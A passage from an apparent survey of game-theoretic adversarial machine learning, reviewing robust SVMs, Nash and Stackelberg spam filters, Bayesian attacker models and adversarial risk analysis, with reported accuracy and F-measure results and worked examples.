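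For the restrained attack, let eᵢⱼ be the upper limit in its constraint. The second condition becomes sᵢ ≥ Σⱼ eᵢⱼuᵢⱼ, and the third becomes (vᵢⱼ − uᵢⱼ)(xᵢⱼᵗ − xᵢⱼ) = wⱼ for malicious points. The third condition, as published, is flawed because if any malicious point already equals its target in feature j, the gap xᵢⱼᵗ − xᵢⱼ is zero, which forces wⱼ to be zero regardless of the other points. Zhou and colleagues state separately that no feature moves farther than its gap, which would hold such a feature still, but they leave that limit out of the training problem. The omission matters most when the target is a single email, because most words appear in neither that email nor a given malicious one, so their gaps are zero.

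Other limits lead to convex problems in the same way. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) uses a ball around each training point, as the worst-case game of 2011 did, but gives each point its own radius. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) proved that the ordinary support vector machine also solves a worst-case problem of this kind, but one where the disturbances cannot all reach their maximum at once. Under the 2012 limits, every malicious point can move as far as its own limit permits at the same time, which suits a spammer who rewrites a whole campaign.

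### Accuracy under attack

Zhou and colleagues deliberately tested their classifiers on an attack that matches neither model. For each malicious test point, they picked a random legitimate test point and moved every feature a fraction f of the way towards it. In training, the restrained model used the average legitimate point as its target instead. At f = 1, the malicious point becomes a copy of a legitimate one, and no classifier can tell them apart.

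The first data set consisted of artificial points with two features and well-separated classes, and results were averaged over 100 runs. An ordinary support vector machine classified 100% of points correctly without an attack, 75% at f = 0.5, and 50% at f = 0.7. The free-range model with C_f = 0.5 stayed at 99.6% up to f = 0.5 and fell to 93% at f = 0.7. The restrained model with C_δ = 0.3 did slightly better at f = 0.7, with 95.4%.

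The free-range model lost accuracy when it assumed too strong an attack. With C_f = 0.9, its accuracy was 50% even when nobody attacked. The assumed attack moves every malicious point a fraction C_f of the way towards the lowest-scoring corner of the feature range. To keep the classes apart, the learner needs weights for which malicious points score at least 1/(1 − C_f) times as far above that corner as legitimate points do. This factor is 2 at C_f = 0.5 but 10 at C_f = 0.9. When no weights come close to meeting this condition, the learner gives every point the same label.

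The real data were Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and a collection of 350,000 web pages with 254 features. Some of the pages were spam built to mislead search engines. The classifiers trained on about 230 emails or 3,500 pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for selected settings.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
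| **Emails** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 68.6 | 59.1 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 59.8 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 58.6 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 59.7 |
| **Web pages** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 87.1 | 76.9 | 65.9 | 51.2 | 42.8 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 64.3 | 43.6 |
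| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 | 45.4 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 47.8 |

On the emails, the restrained model with C_δ = 0.5 lost one percentage point of accuracy without an attack and gained almost twelve at f = 0.7. On the web pages without an attack, the free-range model with C_f = 0.3 lost about eleven points, while the restrained model with C_ξ = 0.5 lost less than two. The restrained model was also more accurate at f = 0.5. Zhou and colleagues write that the restrained model loses nothing on the web pages when there is no attack, but their results include a loss of about five points at C_ξ = 0.9.

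On a second artificial data set, whose classes lay close together, the restrained model stayed within a percentage point of the ordinary support vector machine at every setting. This is probably because the data lie on both sides of zero and Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1, which forbids any movement across zero, so the model was trained against hardly any attack. The free-range model with C_f = 0.3 gained about nine points at f = 0.5 but lost seven without an attack.

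These tests also don't show what happens when a spammer picks out the features with the largest weights, because the simulated attacker never looks at the filter. The tests also measure accuracy, which counts a blocked legitimate message the same as a missed spam message. On the well-separated data, the restrained model with C_δ = 0.1 had an accuracy of about 88% at every attack strength up to 0.7. Since the attack made no difference, nearly all of the errors were probably legitimate points that the classifier blocked. If the classes were equally large, that would be about a quarter of all legitimate points, which few email providers would accept. Zhou and colleagues left unequal error costs to future work.

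The paper recommends a C_f of at most 0.3, a C_δ of at most 0.5, or a C_ξ of at least 0.5. The learner should start from attacks that experts consider plausible and assume stronger ones until accuracy begins to fall. The constants can differ between features, with C_f set to zero for any feature the attacker cannot change.

### What the minimax game gains and loses

The training problem is a minimax game in which the attacker has no costs and maximises the learner's loss on malicious points. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, acknowledge that limiting the attacker's capabilities instead of modelling its profit implies that the attacker gains whatever the learner loses. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, also classify the model as a zero-sum game and call the free-range version "paranoid" when real attacks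 are mild. By then Zhou and Kantarcioglu had also built a nested game for several types of attacker.

The zero-sum assumption is less harmful here than in the deletion model because the attacker cannot sabotage legitimate mail. Any spammer who wants the lowest possible score and can move freely within the limits has the same best response as the worst-case attacker. The minimax filter is therefore also the Stackelberg leader's best choice against that spammer.

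The filter can still be too cautious, because the model puts no penalty on modifying data and assumes the attacker always changes every useful feature as far as the limits allow. In the free-range example, the disguised message still scores 0.25, so the filter blocks it. A spammer for whom changes take effort might not disguise the message at all, but the learner still counts a loss of 0.75 and adjusts its weights to reduce it.

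In return, the learner doesn't need to know the attacker's costs or rely on a unique equilibrium. It also keeps the worst-case guarantee that the number of misclassified training points cannot exceed the sum of the ξᵢ as long as the attack stays within the limits.

Both the guarantee and the exact convex problem require a score that is linear in the features. With a non-linear kernel, the altered point is an input to the kernel function, and finding the worst displacement is no longer a linear program. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, still describe this training problem as non-convex. They offer a convex approximation for two classes if the slope of the loss is bounded, but their approximation for more than two classes is non-convex.

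A learner can also assume that the attacker has both its own loss function and a limit on how far it can move the data. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) does this in a Stackelberg game where the attacker must keep each altered email similar to the original. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a language model assigns to the two texts. In the paper's example, a spammer changes a warning that an account is "compromised" to say that it is "in danger". The new text gets past the filter and has a similarity of 0.992. A string of random letters gives the attacker an even lower loss, 0.443 instead of 0.869, so an attacker without limits would prefer it, although no recipient could read it. Its similarity is only 0.735, so a threshold of 0.9 rules it out. In the paper's experiments, the model with such a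 threshold performed better on average than earlier models.

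## What the spam filtering tests found, 2011–2012

Brückner and Scheffer tested their Stackelberg filters on four collections of real email in 2011, and Brückner and colleagues tested their Nash filters on the same collections in 2012. In both studies, the game-based filters usually beat ordinary ones on mail that arrived after training. The advantage was smaller when the test period was short or the filters had more training emails. The spammers who wrote the later mail had never faced these filters, so the results are better evidence about how the filters handle gradual change in spam than about how they would perform once spammers responded to them.

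### The emails and the score

| Collection | Messages | Different terms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 – April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 – May 2006 |
| Private mail | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 – March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April – July 2007 |

The mailing-list collection combines messages from public lists with spam from a spam trap, a set of addresses that exist only to attract spam. The private collection is the researchers' own mail, including newsletters. TREC 2007 is a public test collection from the Text Retrieval Conference. According to Brückner, spam makes up 65% to 77% of each collection.

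The tests need correct delivery dates because each filter learns from old mail and then classifies newer mail. In 2009 Brückner and Scheffer rejected the standard TREC collections because the spam had false delivery dates. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Virus Bulletin, 2007) reports that the organisers took about 22,000 spam messages from May 2006 and altered each one so that it seemed to have reached the same server in the same period as some legitimate message. The 2007 collection avoids this problem because, according to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, it contains all the mail that reached one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007.

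Both studies used the F-measure to score the filters. Precision, P, is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall, R, is the share of spam that the filter blocks. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

F = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose 650 spam and 350 honest messages arrive, and the filter blocks 610 of the spam messages and 30 of the honest ones. Then precision (P) is 0.953, recall (R) is 0.938 and F is 0.946. Blocking one more honest message would lower F slightly less than missing one more spam message. F is therefore an odd choice for these studies, given their argument that providers want almost no false alarms. Its useful range is also narrower than 0 to 1, since a filter that blocked everything would score between 0.79 and 0.87 on mail with 65% to 77% spam.

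### An attacker who plays the equilibrium

Nobody knows whether real spammers play a Nash equilibrium, so Brückner and colleagues simulated spammers who do. The learner trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. The simulated attacker drew a different sample of the same size from the same period, computed the equilibrium for it, and altered the emails to match it. The filters then classified the attacker's sample before and after the changes. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions, first without the attack and then with it.

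| | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression | Support vector machine | Nash support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 → 0.912 | 0.924 → 0.925 | 0.955 → 0.928 | 0.939 → 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 → 0.958 | 0.984 → 0.976 | 0.987 → 0.961 | 0.985 → 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 → 0.903 | 0.944 → 0.912 | 0.961 → 0.932 | 0.957 → 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 → 0.955 | 0.979 → 0.961 | 0.979 → 0.960 | 0.981 → 0.968 |

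The attack on the two logistic filters comes from a different game than the attack on the two support vector machines, so each filter can be compared directly only with the other one in its pair.

On the provider's mail, the attack lowers logistic regression's score from 0.957 to 0.912. If its errors were evenly split before the attack, it missed about 9 of the 200 spam messages and blocked about 9 of the 200 legitimate ones. If the attack did not change the number of legitimate messages blocked, the number of missed spam messages rose to about 25. Nash logistic regression scores about 0.925 with or without the attack.

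On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression scores 0.033 lower than ordinary logistic regression without an attack and only 0.013 higher with the attack. It therefore has the higher average score only if the probability of the attack is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the loss is 0.003 and the gain is 0.018, so a probability above about 14% is enough. Without an attack, the Nash support vector machine has a smaller loss on the provider's mail, and on TREC 2007 it scores slightly higher than the ordinary version.

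The simulation favours the Nash filters because the attacker has exactly the cost function they assume, including the value of ρ_A. It may also understate how vulnerable ordinary filters are, because the simulated attacker responds to a Nash filter. A spammer who knew that the provider used logistic regression could choose words to evade that filter instead.

### Wins and losses on later email

To test the filters on real changes in spam, Brückner and Scheffer trained each method 20 times, each time on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the 4,000 oldest in each collection. They then divided all the later emails into 20 successive periods and compared every pair of methods in each period with a paired t-test at the 5% level. A significant difference counted as a win for the method with the higher F-measure. With four collections, each pair of methods was compared 80 times. Brückner and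 colleagues used the same kind of comparison in 2012.

The table gives the wins and losses of the main game-based filters.

| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic loss (2011) | Nash logistic regression (2011) | Nash logistic regression (2012) | Nash support vector machine (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 to 6 | 72 to 0 | 57 to 8 | 65 to 2 |
| Logistic regression | 57 to 5 | 72 to 0 | 59 to 5 | 71 to 2 |
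| Support vector machine for invariances | 30 to 18 | 40 to 6 | 57 to 5 | 57 to 3 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 48 to 9 | 57 to 2 | – | – |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 23 to 10 | 33 to 17 | – | – |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 to 14 | – | – | 30 to 22 |

The game-based filters clearly did better than ordinary ones. The order of moves mattered much less. In 80 tests, the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss was significantly better than Nash logistic regression 16 times and significantly worse 14 times. If the two filters were equally good in every period, about 4 of the tests would still be significant by chance. Thirty significant results suggest that the better filter varies from period to period, and that neither is better overall.

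These counts do not show how large the differences were. The 80 results are also not independent, because the tests use the same 20 models of each method for all 20 periods of a collection. A method that is slightly better throughout one collection can win all 20 periods there.

The loss function does not explain the success of the Nash support vector machine. Brückner and colleagues also trained a support vector machine with the same trigonometric loss but without modeling an attacker. It did worse than the ordinary support vector machine 53 times and never better, and it did worse than the Nash version 74 times and better twice.

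The results for the ordinary filters are less stable. In 2011, logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44 times and lost 6 times. In 2012, on the same four collections, it won twice and lost 40 times. Details of training or tuning probably affect these baselines a lot. The Stackelberg filter did well against the ordinary filters in both years. In Brückner's thesis, which has the later baselines, it beat the support vector machine 63 to 5 and logistic regression 68 to 5.

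How well the worst-case method did against the Stackelberg filter also depended on which version was tested. The 2011 study used the version of Teo and colleagues' method in which the attacker scales word counts, and the Stackelberg filter beat it only 30 to 18. The thesis used the version in which the attacker deletes words, and the Stackelberg filter won 56 to 1.

### Alternative explanations for the gain

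Some of the gain may come simply from blocking more email. The filters were trained on equal numbers of spam and honest emails, but most of the later mail was spam. On such mail, a filter that blocks more readily can have a higher F-measure, and the game-based filters probably block more readily because their training assumes that spam scores will fall. Neither study included an ordinary filter with its threshold adjusted for the higher share of spam.

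Tests that Brückner and Scheffer ran in 2009 suggest that the Nash filter's advantage comes from more than its threshold. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random spam message gets a higher score than a random legitimate one, and which does not depend on a threshold. With 200 training messages, the Nash filter still did significantly better than logistic regression and the support vector machine on 65,000 public and 40,000 private emails.

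The 2009 tests give less support to the argument that attackers pursue their own interests. On the public mail, the filter for an attacker with the opposite loss and a modification cost did slightly better than the Nash filter with separate losses. The two did equally well on the private mail. The worst-case Stackelberg filter may therefore have done poorly in 2011 more because of how it limits changes than because of the attacker's goal.

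Separate losses did help when the two players valued messages differently. In another 2009 experiment, the provider paid to store each message it did not recognise as spam, in proportion to the file size, while the spammer cared equally about every spam message and not at all about honest mail. Brückner and Scheffer varied the threshold and compared storage costs with the share of honest mail delivered. The Nash filter with these costs gave the best trade-off at almost every threshold, often by several standard errors. The 2011 and 2012 studies set all cost factors equal, so they did not retest this advantage.

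### Short periods and larger training sets

On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well, with a slight advantage for some of the game-based filters. Brückner and Scheffer believe this is because spam changed very little in the three months the collection covers. In the simulation, the Nash filters did help on the same collection once the attacker altered the emails, which supports their explanation and suggests that the real mail did not change in the way the game predicts.

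The game-based filters' advantage also shrank as training data increased. On the provider's mail, both studies varied the number of training emails from 50 to 3,200, and the advantage was clearest with few emails. Brückner and colleagues conclude that their filters are most useful for small to medium samples. Brückner notes that real spam filters learn from millions of emails, so a provider would usually be working where the measured advantage is smallest.

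The Nash line search took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. The Stackelberg version with linear loss was the fastest of the 2011 game-based filters, because the attacker's reply to it has a simple formula. As the sample size increased, the filters differed more in running time and less in accuracy.

### Drift and response

The later emails are the same whichever filter a researcher tests, whereas the attacker in a prediction game changes the data in response to the filter. Spammers in 2008 and 2009 changed some of their mail to get past the filters of the time, but they could not respond to the 20 models in the experiment. The tests on later mail therefore measure how well a filter withstands drift, while the simulation measures how well it withstands an attacker who behaves as the model assumes. Neither shows how real spammers would respond to a Nash or Stackelberg filter.

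The filters also never learned from the mail they classified. On the provider's collection, a filter trained on the oldest emails from 2007 was still classifying mail from April 2010. The TREC competition was closer to practice. Its filters received messages one at a time in date order, according to NIST's *Overview*, and the four test conditions in NIST's *Proceedings* include immediate and delayed feedback. A provider who retrains every few weeks would care most about the first of the 20 periods, but the win counts give the last period the same weight.

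Brückner also tested a learner who moves second, building the filter after seeing the new emails. This learner has 400 old emails with labels and 400 new ones without, and gives more weight to old emails that resemble the new ones. He tried four ways of choosing the weights. None of them significantly improved on equal weights, except on the mailing lists.

Weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If half of 400 emails count double and the rest count for nothing, the effective number is 200. On the private mail, two of the methods brought this number below 100. This reduction cannot be the whole explanation, since one method beat all the others on the mailing lists despite a similar reduction. Brückner suspects that new spam is often about an entirely different subject, such as drugs instead of watches, so there may be no old spam that resembles it.

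If he is right, the prediction games have the same difficulty, because they model future spam as old spam with limited changes, and a campaign for a different product is not a disguised version of the old one. In that case, the game-based filters may have done better on later mail because they leave a wider margin for spam, even if they predicted the changes incorrectly.

### Choosing ρ_A without seeing the attack

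The learner has to choose a value for ρ_A, the weight of the modification cost, before seeing the attacker's reply. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training Nash filters on emails from the oldest 2,000 in each collection and comparing settings on emails from the next 2,000. This made the learner's own penalty weight, ρ_L, fairly easy to choose. But ρ_A had almost no effect on the F-measure for the held-out mail, although both weights mattered much more for the later test mail.

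The time span helps explain this. If the provider's mail arrived at a steady rate, 2,000 messages would cover about two weeks, while the test mail covers almost three years. Brückner and colleagues conclude that ρ_A is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the later period or other knowledge of the attacker. On all four collections, they set it to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine. They chose these values because they generally did best on the held-out mail over a wide range of ρ_L.

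In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer chose both weights by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the sample and testing on the rest. All of that mail came from the training period, so it contained even less information about how spam would change. Their good results show that this procedure can find a useful setting, but not that the setting describes real spammers.

### Changes to spam and honest mail

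The games also predict how many words senders will change. For Nash logistic regression on the provider's mail, Brückner and colleagues calculated an average of 22.5 additions and 31.2 deletions per spam message, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 per honest message. On the mailing lists, the figures for spam were only 8.6 and 10.9, even though ρ_A was the same. Brückner attributes such differences to ρ_L, which he tuned separately for each collection. A smaller ρ_L allows larger weights, which lead senders to make larger changes.

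The Stackelberg game with logistic loss gives a similar pattern. At ρ_A = 16, Brückner and Scheffer found about 21 word changes per spam message and 0.6 per honest one. At ρ_A = 64, the figures were about 16 and 0.0. These are predictions from the model, and neither study compared them with the words spammers actually added or removed.

Honest mail hardly changes on average, which is reassuring because most honest senders do not write with filters in mind, though Brückner and Scheffer point out that newsletter senders are an exception. The low average could still hide large changes to a few messages. The logistic loss gives blocked senders the most reason to change, so in the simulation some honest messages that the filter would have wrongly blocked may change enough to get through. This would make every filter look more accurate in the simulated attack. It cannot account for the whole advantage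 of the game-based filters, because the Nash filter also beat the ordinary ones in the 2009 tests, where Brückner and Scheffer did not let honest senders change anything.

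## Uncertainty about the attacker's goals, from 2013

In the Nash and Stackelberg games of 2009 to 2012, the learner knows the attacker's cost function exactly. No email provider knows this much about spammers, and Brückner and colleagues found it hard to estimate even the single number ρ_A from old mail. Since 2013, researchers have replaced the known cost function with a probability distribution over several possible ones.

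This makes the contest a Bayesian game. The attacker has a type, which fully describes its costs. It knows its own type, but the learner has only a prior, which gives the probability of each type. The attacker's strategy is a rule σ that assigns an altered sample σ(t) to every type t. A pair (w*, σ*) is a Bayesian equilibrium if w* minimises the learner's expected cost over all types when the attacker follows σ*, and σ*(t) minimises the cost of each type t when the learner plays w*. With only one possible type, this is a Nash equilibrium.

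### A prior over the attacker's costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this idea to models that predict a number. The costs are squared errors, as in the one-input game:

Learner: Σᵢ cᵢ(w·x̂ᵢ − yᵢ)² + ‖w‖²

Attacker: Σᵢ dᵢ(w·x̂ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

As before, zᵢ is the attacker's target. The factor dᵢ expresses how much the attacker cares about message i compared with the cost of changing it, so it corresponds to 1/γ in the one-input game. The learner has a prior over these factors and knows everything else. For given factors, the attacker's best response is

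x̂ᵢ = xᵢ − w dᵢ(w·xᵢ − zᵢ)/(1 + dᵢ‖w‖²).

Because dᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the average of several attackers' replies differs from the reply of an average attacker. In the earlier one-input game, with x = 1 and no regulariser, the learner wants a prediction of 1 and the attacker wants 0. Suppose the learner gives probability ½ to an attacker with γ = 1, who replies with x̂ = 1/(1 + w²), and ½ to one whose penalty for changing the input is so high that x̂ stays at 1. The learner's best response is to set w to the average of x̂ divided by the average of x̂². The learner and both attackers are all playing best responses only at w ≈ 1.21, where the first attacker plays x̂ ≈ 0.41.

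When the learner was certain that γ = 1, this game had no equilibrium, because the learner responded to each smaller input with a larger weight. Now that the learner is uncertain, a very large weight would make the prediction for the unaltered input inaccurate. If the learner replaced the two attackers with one average attacker (d = ½, so γ = 2), the game would again have no Nash equilibrium.

The learner's expected squared error on one message shows why uncertainty has this effect. If m is the mean of x̂ over the types and S is its covariance matrix, the expected error is

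(w·m − y)² + wᵀSw.

The second term acts as an extra regulariser. It penalises weight on the features that different attackers would change by different amounts.

Großhans and colleagues gave conditions for a unique Bayesian equilibrium with squared costs. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extended the result to other smooth convex costs, including the logistic loss. They use Rosen's condition, averaged over the prior. Let g_t be the pseudo-gradient when the attacker has type t, and let u_t = (w, σ(t)) and v_t = (w′, σ′(t)) come from two different pairs of strategies. If the choice sets are convex, closed and bounded, there is exactly one equilibrium whenever

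E[(g_t(u_t) − g_t(v_t))·(u_t − v_t)] > 0 for every two such pairs,

where E is the average over types. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example with two attackers fails it near w = 0 and x̂ = 0, yet has only one equilibrium.

### Computing and testing the Bayesian strategy

Großhans and colleagues' algorithm searches for a fixed point by computing the attacker's replies to the current w, refitting w to them, and repeating. In the example, starting from w = 1 gives 1.2 and then 1.207, after which the weight barely changes. Averages over a continuous prior rarely have a formula, so Guo and colleagues approximated the attacker's reply with a first-order Taylor expansion when they ran this algorithm. They point out that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

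They offer two solvers that do have one, if the uniqueness condition or a stronger form of it holds. The first handles a finite list of types. In each round it draws a type at random and updates only the learner's weights and that type's reply, so the work per round does not grow with the number of types, although the storage does. With 400 emails, 541,713 terms and ten types, the attacker's strategy consists of about 2.2 billion numbers.

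Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian strategy with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test, without minimax, on the public Spambase emails. They trained on 500 emails, tested on 500 others, drew 500 sets of attacker factors from the prior, and repeated this for ten random splits. The Nash learner assumed that the factors equalled their average. Both it and regularised linear regression did fairly well when the prior was narrow but had large errors when it was wide. Guo and colleagues' own Bayesian method had lower errors than all the others, including the fixed-point algorithm.

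The simulated attackers came from the same prior that the Bayesian learners used, so the test shows the value of correct beliefs. One of the priors is also odd because it allows negative factors, and an attacker with a negative factor wants to miss its own target. This prior is a normal distribution, and with the test's default mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1, it makes a factor negative about 16% of the time.

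The winning method inserts the attacker's reply formula into the learner's cost and then minimises over w. This makes the learner a Stackelberg leader, because it takes into account how the reply changes with w, although Guo and colleagues present the solution as a Bayesian equilibrium. In the example with two attackers, this learner commits to w = 1 and has an expected loss of 0.125, while the equilibrium weight of 1.21 gives 0.15. Part of the method's advantage over the fixed-point algorithm may therefore come from solving a different game.

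### Several filters for several types of attacker

Attackers can differ in more than how much they care about each message, so a single filter may not suit all of them. *Adversarial Learning: Mind Games with the Opponent* (Kantarcioglu, Xi and Zhou, 2017) mentions spammers who want their messages delivered and others who want to flood the network. Some can alter only spam, while others can also alter legitimate mail.

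In 2016, Zhou and Kantarcioglu proposed a nested Stackelberg game for this situation, which Zhou and colleagues describe in their survey. At the lower level, the learner solves a separate Stackelberg game against each type of attacker, obtaining one model from each. At the upper level, it chooses the probability of using each model. Each type of attacker picks its best attack knowing these probabilities, but not which model will classify a given message. The learner chooses the probabilities that give the best average result under its prior over attacker types.

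For example, suppose filter A catches 90% of spam with added words and 40% of spam with deleted words, while filter B does the reverse. Versatile spammers can use either trick, but clumsy ones can only add words. If clumsy spammers send less than half of the spam, the learner should use each filter half the time, which catches 65% of all spam. If they send 80% of the spam, the learner should always use filter A. It then catches 90% of the clumsy spammers' messages and 40% of the versatile spammers' messages, or 80% overall.

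Mixing filters helps here only because versatile spammers react to the probabilities. If every type of spammer had one fixed attack, a mixture's result would be a weighted average of its filters' results, so the best single filter would do at least as well.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) calls the solution of such an upper-level game a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium and notes that computing it is NP-hard, unlike in the game with one known type. The usual method is a mixed-integer linear program. *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2024) sets one up for image classifiers that face a weak or a strong attacker. Yes-or-no variables mark which attack each type chooses, and constraints force that attack to be the type's best reply. The objective multiplies these variables by the learner's probabilities, but replacing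 each product with a new variable makes the program linear.

Zhou and Kantarcioglu tested the nested game on artificial and real data, and found that it gave a more reliable defence against several types of attacker. But the mixture contains only models from the lower-level games, each of which is the best one to use alone against one type. A mixture of other models, or a single compromise filter, may work better.

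### Simulating the attacker

In adversarial risk analysis, the learner treats the attack as uncertain, forecasts it from its own beliefs about the attacker, and chooses the best response to that forecast instead of looking for an equilibrium. David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed the general method in 2009, and Naveiro and colleagues applied it to classifiers in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018). Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues extended it to more than two classes and a wider range of models in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020). They reject the assumption that both sides know each other's costs, because adversaries try to hide such information.

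When a program x̂ arrives at a malware detector, the learner asks which original program x it may have come from. It answers by simulation:

1. Draw a program x from the distribution of clean data.
2. Draw a label for it, using the classifier's probabilities for x.
3. If the label is benign, leave the program unchanged. If it is malicious, draw an attacker from the learner's beliefs and make the change that this attacker would choose.
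4. Keep x if the result matches x̂, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until there are enough originals, average the classifier's probabilities over them, and choose the label with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the incoming program is of kind A, which differs from kind B in one feature. The learner believes that three quarters of attackers with a kind B program would disguise it as A, and that no attacker would change a kind A program. The table shows what happens to programs of both kinds in 1,000 draws.

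| Original | Drawn | Match x̂ after the simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| A, benign | 54 | 54 |
| A, malicious | 6 | 6 |
| B, benign | 8 | 0 |
| B, malicious | 72 | 54 |

A classifier that ignores the attacker gives a program of kind A a 10% probability of being malicious. The simulation keeps 114 originals, 60 of kind A and 54 of kind B. The probability is 10% for each original of kind A and 90% for each of kind B, so the average over all 114 is about 48%.

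This average is too low. The model assumes that only attackers alter programs, so all 54 programs that changed from B to A are malicious. Counting the labels from step 2 gives 60 malicious programs out of 114, or 53%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this changes the verdict from benign to malicious. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) bases the decision on the probability of each label given the observed input, which is 53% for the malicious label here. But Gallego and colleagues' procedure discards the sampled labels needed to calculate it.

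In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues also summed over the possible originals, but for a single attacker whose reasoning they assumed they knew. In step 3, the simulated attacker looks for the change z with the highest expected utility, which is its gain from a misclassification times its estimate of the probability that z will be classified as benign. The learner doesn't know the gain or the estimate, so it draws both from beta distributions.

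The attacker's estimate is harder to model because it is a belief about the learner's verdict. A full model would include what the attacker thinks the learner believes about the attacker, and so on without end. Gallego and colleagues stop after one step and centre the distribution on the classifier's average prediction for programs similar to z.

The experiment used benign programs and three classes of malware, described by 76 yes-or-no features, and let the attacker change at most one feature. An ordinary classifier was 68% accurate on clean data and 52% accurate under attack. The simulation raised accuracy under attack to 66%. A simpler defence, which treated all programs one change away from x̂ as equally likely originals, left accuracy at 52%, so the gain came from modelling the attacker's choice.

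The test favoured the method in two ways. The learner's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values, so Gallego and colleagues did not test the method with mistaken beliefs about the attacker. The attacker also judged each disguise by a simple average of the original classifier's predictions and did not respond to the defended classifier.

Uncertainty about the attacker's goals had no effect in this test. There was only one benign class and changes carried no penalty, so the attacker always chose the change most likely to pass as benign, however much it stood to gain.

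Each prediction needs its own simulation, which is too slow for images. For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues instead simulate attacks of random strength during training, so that the network learns to give similar outputs for the original and the altered input. On handwritten digits, this made a small network more robust to two standard attacks.

### Common priors and private beliefs

The objection to common knowledge applies to Bayesian equilibria too. In the game of Großhans and colleagues, the attacker moves without seeing the filter, so it must work out w*. Because w* depends on the learner's prior, the attacker must know what the learner believes about it. John Harsanyi likewise assumed, in his 1967 proof that finite Bayesian games have equilibria, that all players share a prior and know that they share it. A spammer and an email provider seem unlikely to share one.

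An equilibrium rules out forecasts of the attacker's behavior that the attacker would have a reason to depart from. Adversarial risk analysis has no such requirement, so a spammer who learns about the filter may be able to exploit it, as with Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 filter.

One-sided beliefs can also be wrong about the attacker's costs. In the one-input game, a learner who leads and is sure that γ = 4 commits to w = 2 and expects no loss. If γ is really 0.25, the loss is 0.78. It would have been 0.64 if the learner had ignored the attacker, and 0.56 with the right belief. A learner who gave each value a probability of ½ would choose w = 1 and so do no worse than one who ignored the attacker.

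Zhou and colleagues note that a learner who plays the equilibrium strategy against an opponent who plays badly misses the chance to exploit the opponent's mistakes. They still advise staying with the equilibrium unless the odds clearly favour the learner, because underestimating an opponent is dangerous.

The dispute matters less when the learner moves first. An attacker who sees the filter does not need to know the learner's prior, so a Bayesian Stackelberg game also depends only on the learner's beliefs. Adversarial risk analysis adds the possibility that the attacker sees the filter imperfectly. Both methods need a good prior, whether or not the attacker shares it.

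### Learning about the attacker, 2025–2026

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) shows how a learner who trained a model against one set of attacks can bound the probability that the model fails against another. The learner obtains upper and lower bounds by counting the training points that meet certain conditions under the two sets. The bounds hold with a confidence that the learner chooses in advance. The learner can use them to check whether a model depends too much on one belief about the attacker, but still has to think of the other attacks.

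*SHERLOC* (2026) tries to infer the attacker's parameters from the attacks themselves, and uses them to build a regulariser for that particular attacker. However, different parameters can lead to the same attack. In the one-input game with w = 1, an attacker with γ = 1 and a target of 0 moves the input to 0.5, and so does one with γ = 1/3 and a target of 1/3. The learner cannot tell them apart until it changes the filter. At w = 2, the first attacker moves the input to 0.20 and the second to 0.23. *SHERLOC* therefore treats reproducing the attacker's behaviour and recovering its true parameters as separate tasks. Reproducing the behaviour may be enough for defence as long as the filter does not change much.

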